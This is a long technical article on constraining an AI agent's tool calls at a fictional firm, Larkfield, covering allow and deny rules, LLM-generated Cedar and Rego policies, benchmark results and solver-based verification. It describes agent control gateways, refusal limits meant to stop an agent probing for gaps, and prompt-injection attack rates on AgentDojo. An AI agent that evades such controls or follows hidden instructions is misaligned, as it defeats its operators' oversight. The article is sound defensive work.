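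| Test of the result that allows | Allow a call only if everyone in its audience is known to be an insider | Fails closed |

The new operation raises the number of operations that can break Larkfield's intention from 40 to 41. A list of 30 forbidden operations now covers 73% of them, down from 75%. An allow list that stopped the same 30 also stops the new one, so its coverage rises slightly to 76%.

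Testing the result takes the most work at first, because someone has to extend the program that reports the audience of each Slack call. Once that program covers "channels.publish", the same rule can block a public page and allow one that only Larkfield's staff can open. An allow list would block both pages until someone changed it, and then allow both unless the new rule also checked the arguments.

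Allow lists can also fail open when a provider changes an operation already on the list. If Slack added a "make public" argument to its operation for posting messages, a rule that allowed the operation by name would also allow calls that used it. The Microsoft 365 "permit" rule partly avoids this by requiring "organization" as the audience, but it still wouldn't check a new argument. A stricter rule would refuse any call with an argument the administrator hadn't reviewed.

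### How far a wildcard can reach

Administrators use wildcards to avoid listing hundreds of operations, but it can be hard to tell which operations a pattern includes. Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, studied this problem in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which writes each action as a path, such as "Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/start/action", and lets customers put a wildcard almost anywhere in it.

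Parisel wrote a program that expands a pattern into the actions it matches. If L(w) is the set of actions that match pattern w, a role that allows A and excludes n₁ to nₘ contains

L(A) \ (L(n₁) ∪ … ∪ L(nₘ))

The backslash means "without". For example, "Microsoft.AAD/*" without its read and delete actions contains five actions.

Parisel measured a pattern's reach by arranging all 15,481 actions in Microsoft's June 2025 catalogue as a tree, splitting each action's name into levels at the dots and slashes. Two actions that share only "Microsoft" have one level in common, while two in the same Azure service have at least two. A pattern's score is the smallest number of levels shared by any two actions it matches, so a low score means a wide reach.

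For each action, the program made 40 patterns by replacing a random part of the action's name with a wildcard. It kept the half with the widest reach, made new patterns by altering those slightly, and repeated this for ten rounds. Rules for placing the wildcard excluded obviously broad patterns such as "Microsoft.*".

About half of the resulting pairs of actions came from different services and scored 1. Nearly all the rest scored 2, meaning they were in the same service but otherwise far apart. Fewer than 3% scored 3 or more. One pattern, "Microsoft.Net*ps/delete", allows someone to delete both network security groups and storage backups, because "Network" and "NetApp" start with the same three letters.

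The program searched for the worst patterns, so these figures show how far an innocent-looking pattern can reach, not how far patterns in real use do. Microsoft's built-in roles don't put wildcards in the middle of a name. The score also reflects only the actions' names, so two actions with very different names could both be harmless. Still, any pattern that allows actions can come to allow more without anyone editing it, whenever Microsoft adds an action with a matching name.

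A broad wildcard is often better for a "forbid" rule because it also covers operations added later. Larkfield's RCP uses "s3:*" for this reason, and its condition on the reader's organisation keeps it from blocking staff.

### The cost of default deny

Default deny blocks harmless work whenever the administrator forgets to allow it. If the agent gets a new tool for formatting Drive documents, it can't use it until someone writes a rule, even though formatting exposes nothing. Each refusal takes time to resolve, and the quickest fix is usually a rule that allows too much.

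Anthropic found that 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule letting shell commands run without their approval. It reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run any code, which has almost the same effect. The judge in auto mode therefore sets these broad rules aside, while narrow ones still apply.

Testing a rule before enforcing it can prevent many refusals. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting that evaluates a rule on real requests without enforcing it, and Google's system has a similar setting called dry run. AWS's system counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. If that number stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't block current traffic, but a two-week trial could miss a report that goes to clients once a quarter.

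AWS also offers a log-only mode for the whole engine, which shows every call that default deny would refuse. In this mode no rule can block a call, even if an administrator has marked the rule as active. If Larkfield forgot to switch the engine back after a trial, the gateway would record breaches without stopping them.

When Claude Code refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer method without trying to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person. Larkfield could use the same limits, which would also give the agent fewer chances to search for a gap in the rules.

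### Where Larkfield puts its rules

No single place covers all five services, so the administrator gives each route a main control.

| What to control | Main place | Kind of rule | An unfamiliar sharing operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders reading S3 files | RCP on a member account | Test whether the reader belongs to Larkfield | Outsiders still can't read the files with their own identities |
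| Insiders copying data to outside S3 buckets | Service control policy | Test whether the bucket belongs to Larkfield | Refused if it writes to an outside bucket |
| Anyone sharing Drive files | Google's firm-wide setting, with a separate drive for issued reports | Refuse outside access except to that drive | Depends on how Google applies the setting |
| The agent creating Microsoft 365 links | Gateway | Allow only "organization" links | Refused |
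| The agent posting in Slack | Gateway | Allow only if every member may read the message | Held for a person |
| The agent exposing GitHub code | Token without administrative rights, then the gateway | Allow only the coding operations it needs | Refused |
| The agent writing to clients | Gateway, then a model judge | Allow listed recipients, then check the content in English | Refused by the gateway |

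For staff on Microsoft 365, Slack and GitHub, Larkfield has to use each provider's own settings. If the trial shows that the "organization" rule often refuses links to named colleagues, the administrator can add a rule that checks each named recipient against the staff list before allowing the link.

Running the gateway's coded rules first saves time and tokens, because they can refuse or allow most calls in microseconds and leave the model only the calls that need judgement. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar setup at the payroll company Gusto, which routes its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy with its own tool restrictions and gives the agents narrow permissions before the model judge considers a call.

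## Generating the rules from the written intention

Larkfield's administrator has chosen where each rule will go and now has to write the rules. The intention contains three definitions and three exceptions, and each of the five services needs its own version of them. A language model can draft the rules in minutes, but some may block the agent completely, and others may compile without error and still give the wrong people access.

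Whether a person or a model does the work, the translation has four steps:

1. Split the text into separate requirements.
2. Bind each requirement to operations and arguments in a service's schema, which is the machine-readable description of what its API or tools accept.
3. Write the rules in the policy engine's language.
4. Repair or reject any rule that can't work.

### One clause on two services

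One of Larkfield's exceptions is that a client may read reports that Larkfield has issued to it. The rule for this exception must check that the recipient works for a client, that Larkfield has issued the report, and that the report was issued to that same client. If the rule omits the last check, one client can read another's report. The rule must also grant only read access, because Google Drive can also let people edit.

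| Requirement | Google Drive | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Create a permission | Share a file in a channel |
| Who receives access | The "emailAddress" argument | The channel's members, which the gateway must look up |
| Issued to that client | Look up the file in a register of issued reports | The same lookup |
| Read only | The "role" argument must be "reader" | Nothing to check |

Suppose the gateway does these lookups and adds the answers to each request under "facts". In Cedar, the rule for Drive could be:

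```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"drive_create_permission",
    resource
)
when {
    context.input.type == "user" &&
    context.input.role == "reader" &&
    context.facts.issuedTo.contains(context.input.emailAddress)
};
```

The rule for Slack has to test a whole group of people:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"slack_share_file",
    resource
)
when {
    context.facts.issuedTo.containsAll(context.facts.outsiders)
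};
```

Here "issuedTo" holds the client addresses Larkfield has issued the file to, and "outsiders" holds the addresses of everyone in the channel who isn't in set O.

The Slack rule can block a post that the intention allows. Suppose a channel contains a client's engineer and a contractor, both of whom may read the report. The contractor exception has its own "permit" rule, which requires every outsider in the channel to be a contractor on that project. Neither rule matches the mixed channel, so the gateway refuses the post. Separate rules work in Drive because each call names one recipient. For Slack, the gateway should check the channel's outsiders against one set of everyone whom any exception allows to read the file.

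Slack also needs a rule for adding people to channels, because new members can usually read earlier posts. A translator that produced only one rule per clause and service would miss this one.

The last step catches faults such as a wrong argument name. If a model wrote "email" instead of "emailAddress", Cedar would ignore the rule and the agent couldn't share any report in Drive.

### Defects in the rules a model writes

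How often do such faults occur? Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted them. NOMOS is a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gateway in four passes:

1. **Parse:** ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. **Extract:** a language model turns the clauses into candidate rules. No other pass uses a model.
3. **Resolve:** ordinary code compares each candidate with the tools' schemas, then repairs or rejects faulty ones.
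4. **Materialize:** ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, with the policy sentence behind each one and a log of every repair and rejection.

The model must choose each condition, such as "the booking is in basic economy", from a list that a person prepared, and it can only state when to block a call. When an earlier version let the model write freely, some rules came out backwards and blocked what the policy permitted, a problem the fixed list ended. The model also reads the policy five times, and the compiler keeps only the rules that a majority of readings produce.

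Yu and colleagues used Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, to compile an airline's and a retailer's policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations. The resolve pass found these defects:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands the user's confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
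| Reads an argument its tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Needs a tool that doesn't exist | 5 | 0 |
| Covers every tool, with no way to narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |

Only 10 of the 79 airline candidates and 5 of the 53 retail candidates became rules. Most of the others were duplicates from the five readings (42 airline and 45 retail), so the model's output was much better than those low rates suggest.

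A single faulty rule can still stop the agent from working. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. The compiler fixed the rule by exempting those two tools. Larkfield could easily create the same deadlock with a rule that blocks all tools until a manager approves, if the agent needs a tool to ask the manager.

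A rule may never block anything if it reads the wrong argument name. In rules for a set of office tasks, one condition was meant to stop messages to unknown people. It read an argument called "recipient", but the email tool's argument was called "recipients", so the rule never blocked an email.

When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks and compiled new candidate rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules couldn't work. The checks take milliseconds because they only compare names in the rule with names in the schema. But they examine one rule at a time, so two rules can pass and still deadlock if each blocks the tool the other requires.

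### Replaying past work

A rule can use real tools and arguments and still be wrong. A telecom policy required agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". NOMOS produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when an agent should send one.

To find such rules, NOMOS replays transcripts of an agent that worked without any rules. It counts how many calls each rule would have refused in the runs where the agent completed its task. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%), above the 90% level at which NOMOS flags a problem. The same rule also applied to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The right repair was therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the other.

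Replay flagged none of the airline or retail rules, but it can miss smaller errors. One airline rule enforced the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" by refusing every change to such a booking, including cabin upgrades that another part of the policy allowed. Replay also detects only over-blocking, so a rule that never refuses anything passes even if it was meant to stop a breach.

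### Fewer violations, at a price

Yu and colleagues wrote separate sets of rules by hand to measure violations, so that NOMOS wouldn't be evaluated against its own rules. Among calls that changed something, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer.

Much of the airline improvement depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation clause. If a customer's single "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rates without NOMOS drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the rates with it are 2.6% and 5.3%. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes under the rules, but its success rate on single attempts rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. The retail agent's rate fell from 52.4% to 50.2%. Either difference could be due to chance, although the airline agent did improve significantly at completing the same task several times.

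Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had produced no rule for. It had drawn candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail one. A missing rule causes no error message, so Larkfield's administrator should list every sentence of the intention beside the rules that came from it and investigate any sentence that has no rules.

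The disruption to legitimate work was clearer on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads. It has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each set of tasks and compiled it.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without and with the rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5%, 0% | 79.2%, 70.8% |
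| Travel | 10.0%, 3.6% | 75.0%, 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 7.3%, 0% | 87.5%, 65.0% |
| Slack | 70.5%, 0% | 90.5%, 14.3% |

The losses in banking and travel could be due to chance, but the other two are too large for that. Most of the rules let the agent write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named. A bank customer usually names the person to pay, but a Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The agent then has to find the link to the article by reading messages, which is also how it would find an attacker's link.

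Larkfield's staff make similar requests, such as "tell the team when it's done". The Slack rule above would cause fewer refusals because it checks who can read a channel, regardless of who specified it. A hidden instruction could still make the agent post in an internal channel, which would be a nuisance but wouldn't share anything externally.

### Compiling and being correct

A rule compiles if the policy engine accepts its syntax and recognises its names, but it is correct only if it allows and refuses the right requests. Even the best models write many rules that compile but are incorrect.

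In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave models 375 invented access requirements, each with a schema, and asked for Cedar rules in a single attempt. GPT-6 Astra's answers were valid Cedar 97.9% of the time but fully correct only 33.6% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 100% and 30.7%.

In one requirement from the study, finance managers may issue payments only during business hours. The invoices must be approved unless the manager is on the corporate network. A model might write the network exception as a separate "permit" rule. That rule is valid Cedar, but it also lets a manager on that network issue payments at midnight, because it skips the limit on hours as well as the approval.

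To judge an answer, Zhou and colleagues compared it with reference rules on chosen sets of requests. If P is the set of requests that the model's rules allow, R the set that the reference allows and D the set under examination, the checks are:

- **Ceiling:** P ∩ D ⊆ R. The rules allow nothing beyond the reference.
- **Floor:** R ∩ D ⊆ P. The rules allow everything in the reference.
- **Liveness:** P ∩ R ∩ D ≠ ∅. At least one legitimate request gets through.

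A failed ceiling check means lost coverage, and a failed floor check means over-blocking. An answer counted as correct only if it passed every check for its requirement, so the headline figure doesn't separate dangerous errors from inconvenient ones. Both models passed around 70% of the individual checks, so many of their answers were partly right. AutoCedar, the software that produced the checks, had to interpret the same English as the models, so a model that read an ambiguous sentence differently could fail without making a mistake.

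Zhou and colleagues also trained small models on about 5,400 examples. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 46.9%, beating both large models, although the test came from the same process as its training data. In a separate trial on one invented organisation with a fixed schema, 1,024 further examples raised a small model's score from 7.8% to 94.9% on new combinations of rules. A large company might collect that many verified examples, but Larkfield has twelve.

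### Tests from the same reading

Other studies measure correctness with test requests, and their results depend heavily on where the tests come from. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) describe a system that writes rules in Rego, Open Policy Agent's language. A model breaks each sentence into parts, such as who may do what to which resource and under what condition, and writes rules from them. The system accepted 389 of 485 sentences from an existing collection and produced rules that compiled for 371 of those (95.3%).

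Those rules passed 98.9% of the tests whose expected result was refusal and 82.2% of those whose expected result was permission. A file that allowed nothing would pass every refusal test, so the 98.9% is weaker evidence than it looks. The tests also come from the same extracted parts as the rules. If the model dropped "issued to it" from Larkfield's clause, the rule would let any client read any report, and its tests would still pass because they would omit the same condition. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failed permission tests to faults in the tests themselves.

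*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) measured how much the splitting and checking helped in a closely related system. It compared the full system with the same model given one plain prompt, using 372 sentences. A result counted as correct if it compiled, met a style checker's standards and passed a test of each kind.

| Sentences | One prompt | Full system |
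|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| The 77 for which the plain prompt produced rules | 74.0% | 90.9% |

The threefold difference in the top row is mostly because the plain prompt produced no rules for 295 sentences, and a different prompt might well have done better. The bottom row is a fairer comparison of quality, but it covers only the sentences that the plain prompt could handle.

The study also lists four errors that compile cleanly:

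- The policy forbids something, but the code has no active rule against it. A default refusal can hide this until another rule allows the action.
- A condition such as "when assigned" disappears.
- "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse.
- The code has no default answer, and the software that calls it treats the missing answer as permission.

The full system reduced some of these errors by searching the original sentence for phrases such as "their own" and "pending", then requiring a matching condition in the code. On the 77 shared sentences, it included the needed condition for all 5 sentences about ownership and all 9 about status, compared with 2 and 5 for the plain prompt. These samples are very small, however, and the searches wouldn't detect a missing condition for "issued to it".

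*Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used different models to write the rules and the tests, which made the two less dependent on each other. Both models worked from a software project's code, comments and documentation, without the developers' own policy as a guide. Existing policies would have been a poor reference, since 40.6–55.7% of them, depending on the policy language, failed validation. After repair, 99–100% of the generated policies were valid.

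| Language | Projects | Agreement with the tests | Tests that depended on six or more conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFGA | 75 | 98.2–99.6% | Under 3% |
| Cedar | 53 | 82.0–86.5% | 36.6% |
| Rego | 100 | 76.3–80.2% | 35.8% |

Much of the models' apparent advantage in OpenFGA probably comes from the tests, since each language was tested on different projects. OpenFGA derives access from relationships, such as who owns a document, and 81.9% of its tests depended on at most one condition. Cedar and Rego had similar shares of very complex tests, but their tests also came from different projects. A fair comparison would translate the same requirements into all three languages and use equivalent tests.

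Two people reviewed 390 of the tests and judged 91.5–96.9% correct, depending on the language. However, the tests left part of every set of policies unexercised. For OpenFGA and Rego, the tests took their vocabulary from the generated policy, so they couldn't detect something the policy had left out entirely. When a test disagreed with a policy, Reparo prompted the test-writing model to re-evaluate the test's expected answer, but it didn't do this when a test agreed with a wrong policy, which may have raised the scores.

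Documentation alone was a poor basis for the rules. In a smaller trial on 12 Cedar projects, agreement was 57.9% when the model saw only the documentation and 91.9% when it also saw the code and comments. Larkfield's written intention also leaves out facts that a translator needs, such as where the firm records which reports it has issued.

### Guard code for each tool

Policy languages can be too limited to express some conditions. Zwerdling and colleagues instead have a model match passages in the policy to the tools they affect, then write a small program, called a guard, for each tool. The guard runs just before its tool and can read the arguments, the conversation and the results of other tools. For example, a guard for booking flights can check whether enough seats are left.

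The system writes tests from the examples of compliance and violation, drafts the guard, and revises it until it passes the tests or the attempts run out. The researchers also wrote 61 tests by hand that the system never used. With a correct mapping from policy to tools, guards written by GPT-4.1 passed 82% of these tests on average. With an automatic mapping they passed 75%, partly because the mapping missed some relevant passages. Adding unrelated policies to the document made the mapping worse.

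On 22 airline tasks where the customer asked for something the policy forbids, guards raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5%. The share of tasks it succeeded on in all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%, while repeating the policy to the agent before each action raised that share only to 27.3%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably write better guards.

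A guard can express almost any condition, but it is harder to check than a NOMOS rule. NOMOS can find a wrong argument by comparing two lists of names, whereas a fault in a guard may appear only when someone runs the right test.

### Limits over time

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains that the AgentCore gateway translates English into Cedar rules. According to AWS, the service generates candidate rules, validates them against the tools' schema and uses automated reasoning to check safety conditions.

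A Cedar rule judges one request at a time, so it can't express "no more than three files an hour" unless other software keeps the count. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports on a newer language whose rules can look back at what the agent has already done. For Larkfield, a Dogwood rule could stop the agent from emailing a report unless a manager had approved it within the past hour:

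```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"email_report",
    resource
)
unless temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"ask_manager"::response{
        input.report: context.input.report,
        input.client: context.input.client,
        output.approved: true
    }
};
```

"Formerly within 1h" searches the past hour for an event, and "response" means the manager's answer, so an unanswered request doesn't count. The two "input" lines require the approval to be for the same report and client. If a translator left out the "client" line, approval to send a report to one client would also let the agent send it to another.

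AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains how AWS generates rules from a written document. The software splits the document into single requirements and sets aside any that Dogwood can't express, which a model might otherwise turn into valid rules that do something else. A model translates the rest, and Dogwood's own validator checks the results. If a rule fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

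The examples AWS sets aside include a duty to use sound professional judgement and a ban on weekend transfers, which Dogwood can't enforce because it can't identify the day of the week. Dogwood also can't count across sessions, so if Larkfield tried to limit the agent to ten client files a day, the agent could send ten in one session and ten more in the next.

Limits over time also need more exact wording than people usually give them. "No more than three files an hour" could mean three for each client or three in total, and it could include attempts that the gateway refused. If refused attempts count, an agent that retries after a failure could use up the hour's allowance before any file goes out.

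AWS gives no error rates for the translation. It returns each rule beside the sentence it came from and tells users to compare them, because validation can't confirm that a rule means what its author intended.

### What larger models fix

Larger models now make few syntax errors. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, models without additional training wrote valid rules only 45.1% of the time at 9 billion parameters and 79.7% at 27 billion, even with detailed instructions on Cedar. The two leading models reached 98–100% with a much shorter prompt. Error messages from a validator can help a model fix most of the remaining invalid rules. In Reparo's trials, a model fixed 49 of 51 invalid policies when given these messages, but none when given examples of correct policies.

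Large models still link rules to tools incorrectly, though probably less often. When Yu and colleagues used a leading model to compile the airline policy, 6 of its 91 candidate rules referred to an argument that the tool didn't have. Another rule required authentication, but the airline had no tool for it, so the rule would have blocked all 14 tools. Simple checks against the schema removed all of these faulty rules. The agent completed 46.4% of tasks with the remaining rules and 47.6% with the small model's rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

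Errors of meaning have been harder to eliminate. In the RAISE test, 36.1% of the valid Cedar policies from the untrained 27-billion-parameter model were fully correct, compared with 34.3% of those from GPT-6 Astra and 30.7% from Claude Opus 5. The smaller model had a more helpful prompt, and its valid policies may have been for easier requirements, so it isn't necessarily the better translator. But these results give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

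After its initial training, the 9-billion-parameter model wrote correct policies for 42.9% of requirements. Telling it only that an answer was wrong and letting it retry added 2 percentage points, while telling it which checks had failed, with example requests, added 21. Even with the more specific feedback, more than a third of the policies were still wrong. This feedback also can't reveal that a policy omits a requirement if the checks omit it too.

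## Checking the rules before relying on them

Larkfield's administrator now has rules for all five services, and a language model wrote many of them. Before relying on them, the administrator needs to answer three separate questions.

| Question | What can answer it | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules consistent? | A validator and simple checks for conflicts | The rules may consistently let the wrong people in |
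| Do they satisfy a formal statement? | A solver or a model checker | The statement may contain a mistake |
| Does the statement capture the intention? | People, with example cases and a readable account of what the rules allow | Nobody may have thought of a particular case |

Consistency is the easiest property to check. A validator catches misspelt names, but a valid rule can still contradict itself. For example, a "permit" rule that required a report to be both issued and still in review would never match anything. *AutoCedar* describes a system that tests for this kind of fault by checking that each requirement allows at least one possible request but not every request.

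### How a solver checks a policy

A solver is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, and can often prove that none exist. It can check an access policy in three steps:

1. Translate the policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.
2. Translate "no outsider can read these files" into a second formula.
3. Search for a request that satisfies the first formula and breaks the second.

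If the solver finds a request that violates the statement, the administrator has an example of the fault. If it proves that no such request exists, the statement holds for every request the formulas can describe, including those nobody would have thought to test.

Suppose the administrator wants staff to be able to read a bucket and writes this AWS rule:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
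  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::larkfield-data/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIfExists":
      {"aws:PrincipalOrgID": "larkfield-org-id"}
  }
}
```

It looks safe because it names Larkfield's organisation. To check it by hand, let *e* mean "the request names an organisation" and let *o* be that organisation. For any request to read a file in the bucket, the policy P and the statement S are:

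P: e ⇒ (o = Larkfield)

S: e ∧ (o = Larkfield)

P means "if the request names an organisation, it is Larkfield". S means "the request names an organisation, and it is Larkfield". The solver looks for a request that satisfies P ∧ ¬S, meaning P is true and S is false. There are only three kinds of request to consider:

| Organisation in the request | P allows it | S accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Yes | Yes |
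| Another organisation | No | No |
| None | Yes | No |

The last row shows a breach. An anonymous visitor belongs to no organisation, so the condition has nothing to compare and counts as met. In Larkfield's organisation-wide "Deny" rule, "IfExists" kept anonymous visitors out, but in this "Allow" rule it lets them in. If the administrator changes the condition to "StringEquals", P becomes the same as S, which proves that no request can satisfy the corrected rule and break S.

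A real policy may have dozens of statements. The solver joins all the "Allow" statements with "or", does the same for the "Deny" statements, and requires a request to match the first group but not the second:

(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

The administrator should also check that the rules still let staff read the files they need. Replaying past work, as NOMOS does, can reveal some over-blocking too, but only for calls the agent has already made.

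### Zelkova and Access Analyzer

AWS has used this method for years. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates AWS policies into formulas and runs several solvers on them at once. Users write the statement they want to check as a second AWS policy, and Zelkova determines whether the original policy allows anything the second doesn't. In 2018, AWS services were calling it millions of times a day. On a million randomly chosen questions, 99% of the answers took at most 160 milliseconds. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't translate, and Larkfield should treat that answer as a failure.

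The method finds faults that a search for suspicious text would miss. In one example from Backes and colleagues, a policy lets everyone read a course's files but stops students from reading the exam answers. It has no rule for people outside the university, so they can read the answers. Another policy is meant to accept messages from one source, but it also accepts messages that don't name a source, much like Larkfield's faulty rule.

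Customers can use Zelkova through IAM Access Analyzer, which looks for resources that outsiders can reach. The customer chooses an AWS account or organisation as the "zone of trust", and the analyzer reports any policy that gives access to someone outside it. AWS lists 15 resource types for this check, including S3 buckets, encryption keys, message queues and database snapshots. Six of these were later additions that AWS (2022) announced together. Customers can also preview a policy's effect before deploying it.

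The findings can arrive late:

| Change | Usual or maximum delay |
|---|---|
| A new or edited policy on a resource | About 30 minutes |
| A change to an S3 access point that spans several Regions | Up to 6 hours |
| A change to a resource control policy, or a failure in log delivery | Until the next periodic scan, within 24 hours |

If Larkfield loosened its organisation-wide limit by mistake on Monday morning, the analyzer might not report it until Tuesday. An administrator can request a new scan of a resource that already has a finding. The analyzer also works separately in each Region (a geographical group of Amazon data centres), so it would miss a bucket in a Region where nobody had turned it on.

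An empty list of findings does not rule out external sharing. For S3, the analyzer examines bucket policies, access control lists and access points. It would not report a signed download link or replication into another company's bucket, because neither changes these settings. Everyone in the zone of trust counts as an insider, including a former contractor who still has an AWS identity. A separate, paid analyzer can list which insiders have access to chosen buckets.

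*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* explains AWS's formal definition of "public", which treats any account or network named in a policy as trusted. So a bucket whose policy names a competitor's account could count as "not public". Larkfield therefore has to check the stronger condition that no outsider can read the bucket, apart from the exceptions in E.

### Several policies at once

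AWS may consult several policies for one request, so checking each policy separately can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two accounts. A bucket's policy allows account 111 to read its files but doesn't mention Ace, an identity in that account. Ace's own policy allows it to read the bucket. Checking only the bucket's policy suggests that AWS would refuse Ace, but AWS allows the request because account 111 can pass its access on to Ace. If Larkfield named a supplier's account in a bucket policy, the supplier could decide which of its staff read the files.

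Barnett and colleagues built a model of how AWS combines policies and compared it with the real system on about 1,500 tests, and the two agreed every time. A third program, based on AWS's public documentation, missed two unusual cases, and AWS has since changed the documentation. A checker based only on a provider's documentation could therefore prove something that isn't true of the service.

Checking the rules matters for Google Cloud because Google doesn't publish a formal definition, so Gouglidis and colleagues built their model from public documentation. They used a model checker, which explores every state of a model and returns a counterexample when a statement fails. The statement that Alice could publish messages across a whole project failed because she had the publisher role for only one topic.

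Companies other than cloud providers can also build such a checker. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes one that Stedi, a software company, built on Microsoft's Z3 solver. Stedi uses it to help show that the company's own accounts can't read customers' data. Larkfield can use existing tools for S3 and for the Cedar rules at its gateway. Its sharing settings in Drive, Microsoft 365, Slack and GitHub aren't written in either policy language, so it needs live tests for those.

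### Deriving the formal statement from the text

A solver can only check the statement someone gives it. *AutoCedar* derives that statement, which it calls a verification plan, from written requirements before a model writes the final rules. It builds the plan as follows:

1. Split the document into sentences and define the vocabulary, such as "album" and "band member".
2. Map each sentence to the requests it affects, and record whether it offers a new way to get access or restricts every way.
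3. Translate each requirement into a short Cedar condition.
4. Have a person or a second model review each piece.
5. Combine the approved pieces into floors, which are requests the rules must allow, and ceilings, which limit what they may allow.

In the paper's example, band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The plan has two floors and a ceiling:

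floor 1 = band member ∧ ¬embargo

floor 2 = producer ∧ ¬embargo

ceiling = floor 1 ∨ floor 2

The embargo applies to both floors because it restricts everyone. The ceiling is the two floors combined because the document says it lists every permitted case. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy, the solver found that the producer could download a track under embargo, which broke the ceiling. Giving a model this example also tells it to tighten the policy rather than loosen it.

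To test whether policies that satisfied the plan were correct, the researchers prepared 200 cases, each pairing a written requirement with a reference policy withheld from the system. They gave GPT-6-Luna the same requirements with and without AutoCedar.

| Method | Policies equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|
| Direct generation | 132 of 200 (66.0%) |
| AutoCedar | 178 of 200 (89.0%) |

AutoCedar completed 197 of the 200 policies, and all 197 satisfied their plans. Of these, 178 (90.4%) were correct. The other 19 followed plans that were wrong. Seventeen of them, about one in twelve of the 197, would have allowed a request that the reference refused, because their plans required it.

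Larkfield may get worse results than these, because a model wrote the requirements from structured specifications and they were more explicit than most company documents. But the researchers haven't yet tested the system with people reviewing the pieces, and a careful reviewer might catch some of the faulty plans.

The system did even better on CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks, where it produced a policy that satisfied the plan every time. But CedarBench supplies the plans, so the score measures how well the system turns a plan into rules, not whether the plan captures someone's intention.

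A harder test used 316 requests based on real requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. Each method had to create its own vocabulary as well as write the rules.

| Method | Requests its vocabulary could express | Correct decisions on those requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 253 | 109 |
| AutoCedar | 270 | 268 |

Direct generation often used broad terms for the healthcare requirements, which could express many requests but lost the distinctions needed to decide them. Larkfield could make the same mistake if its vocabulary included "client" but had no way to record which client a report belonged to.

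AutoCedar's plan also covers only the actions that the document mentions, so no check would reject a rule in the final policy that allowed some other action. For Larkfield, the plan should therefore include every operation on the administrator's list, even though the director's text names none of them.

### Reading back what a policy allows

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the intention, and this is easier when they can read what the rules allow. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* describes Access Analyzer as a way to make this comparison without writing formulas. The tool identifies who has access, and the customer confirms which access is intended. Larkfield's director may not be able to write a formula for the contractor exception, but could easily spot a supplier who shouldn't have access.

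Asking a chatbot to explain the policy is less reliable. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2026), Vatsa, Hall and Eiers gave reasoning models AWS policies and asked whether each policy would allow or refuse particular requests. The models were right only 59.1–67.9% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50%, yet their explanations of the same policies were fluent and consistent. Newer models may do better, but a fluent explanation would still not be evidence that the policy is right.

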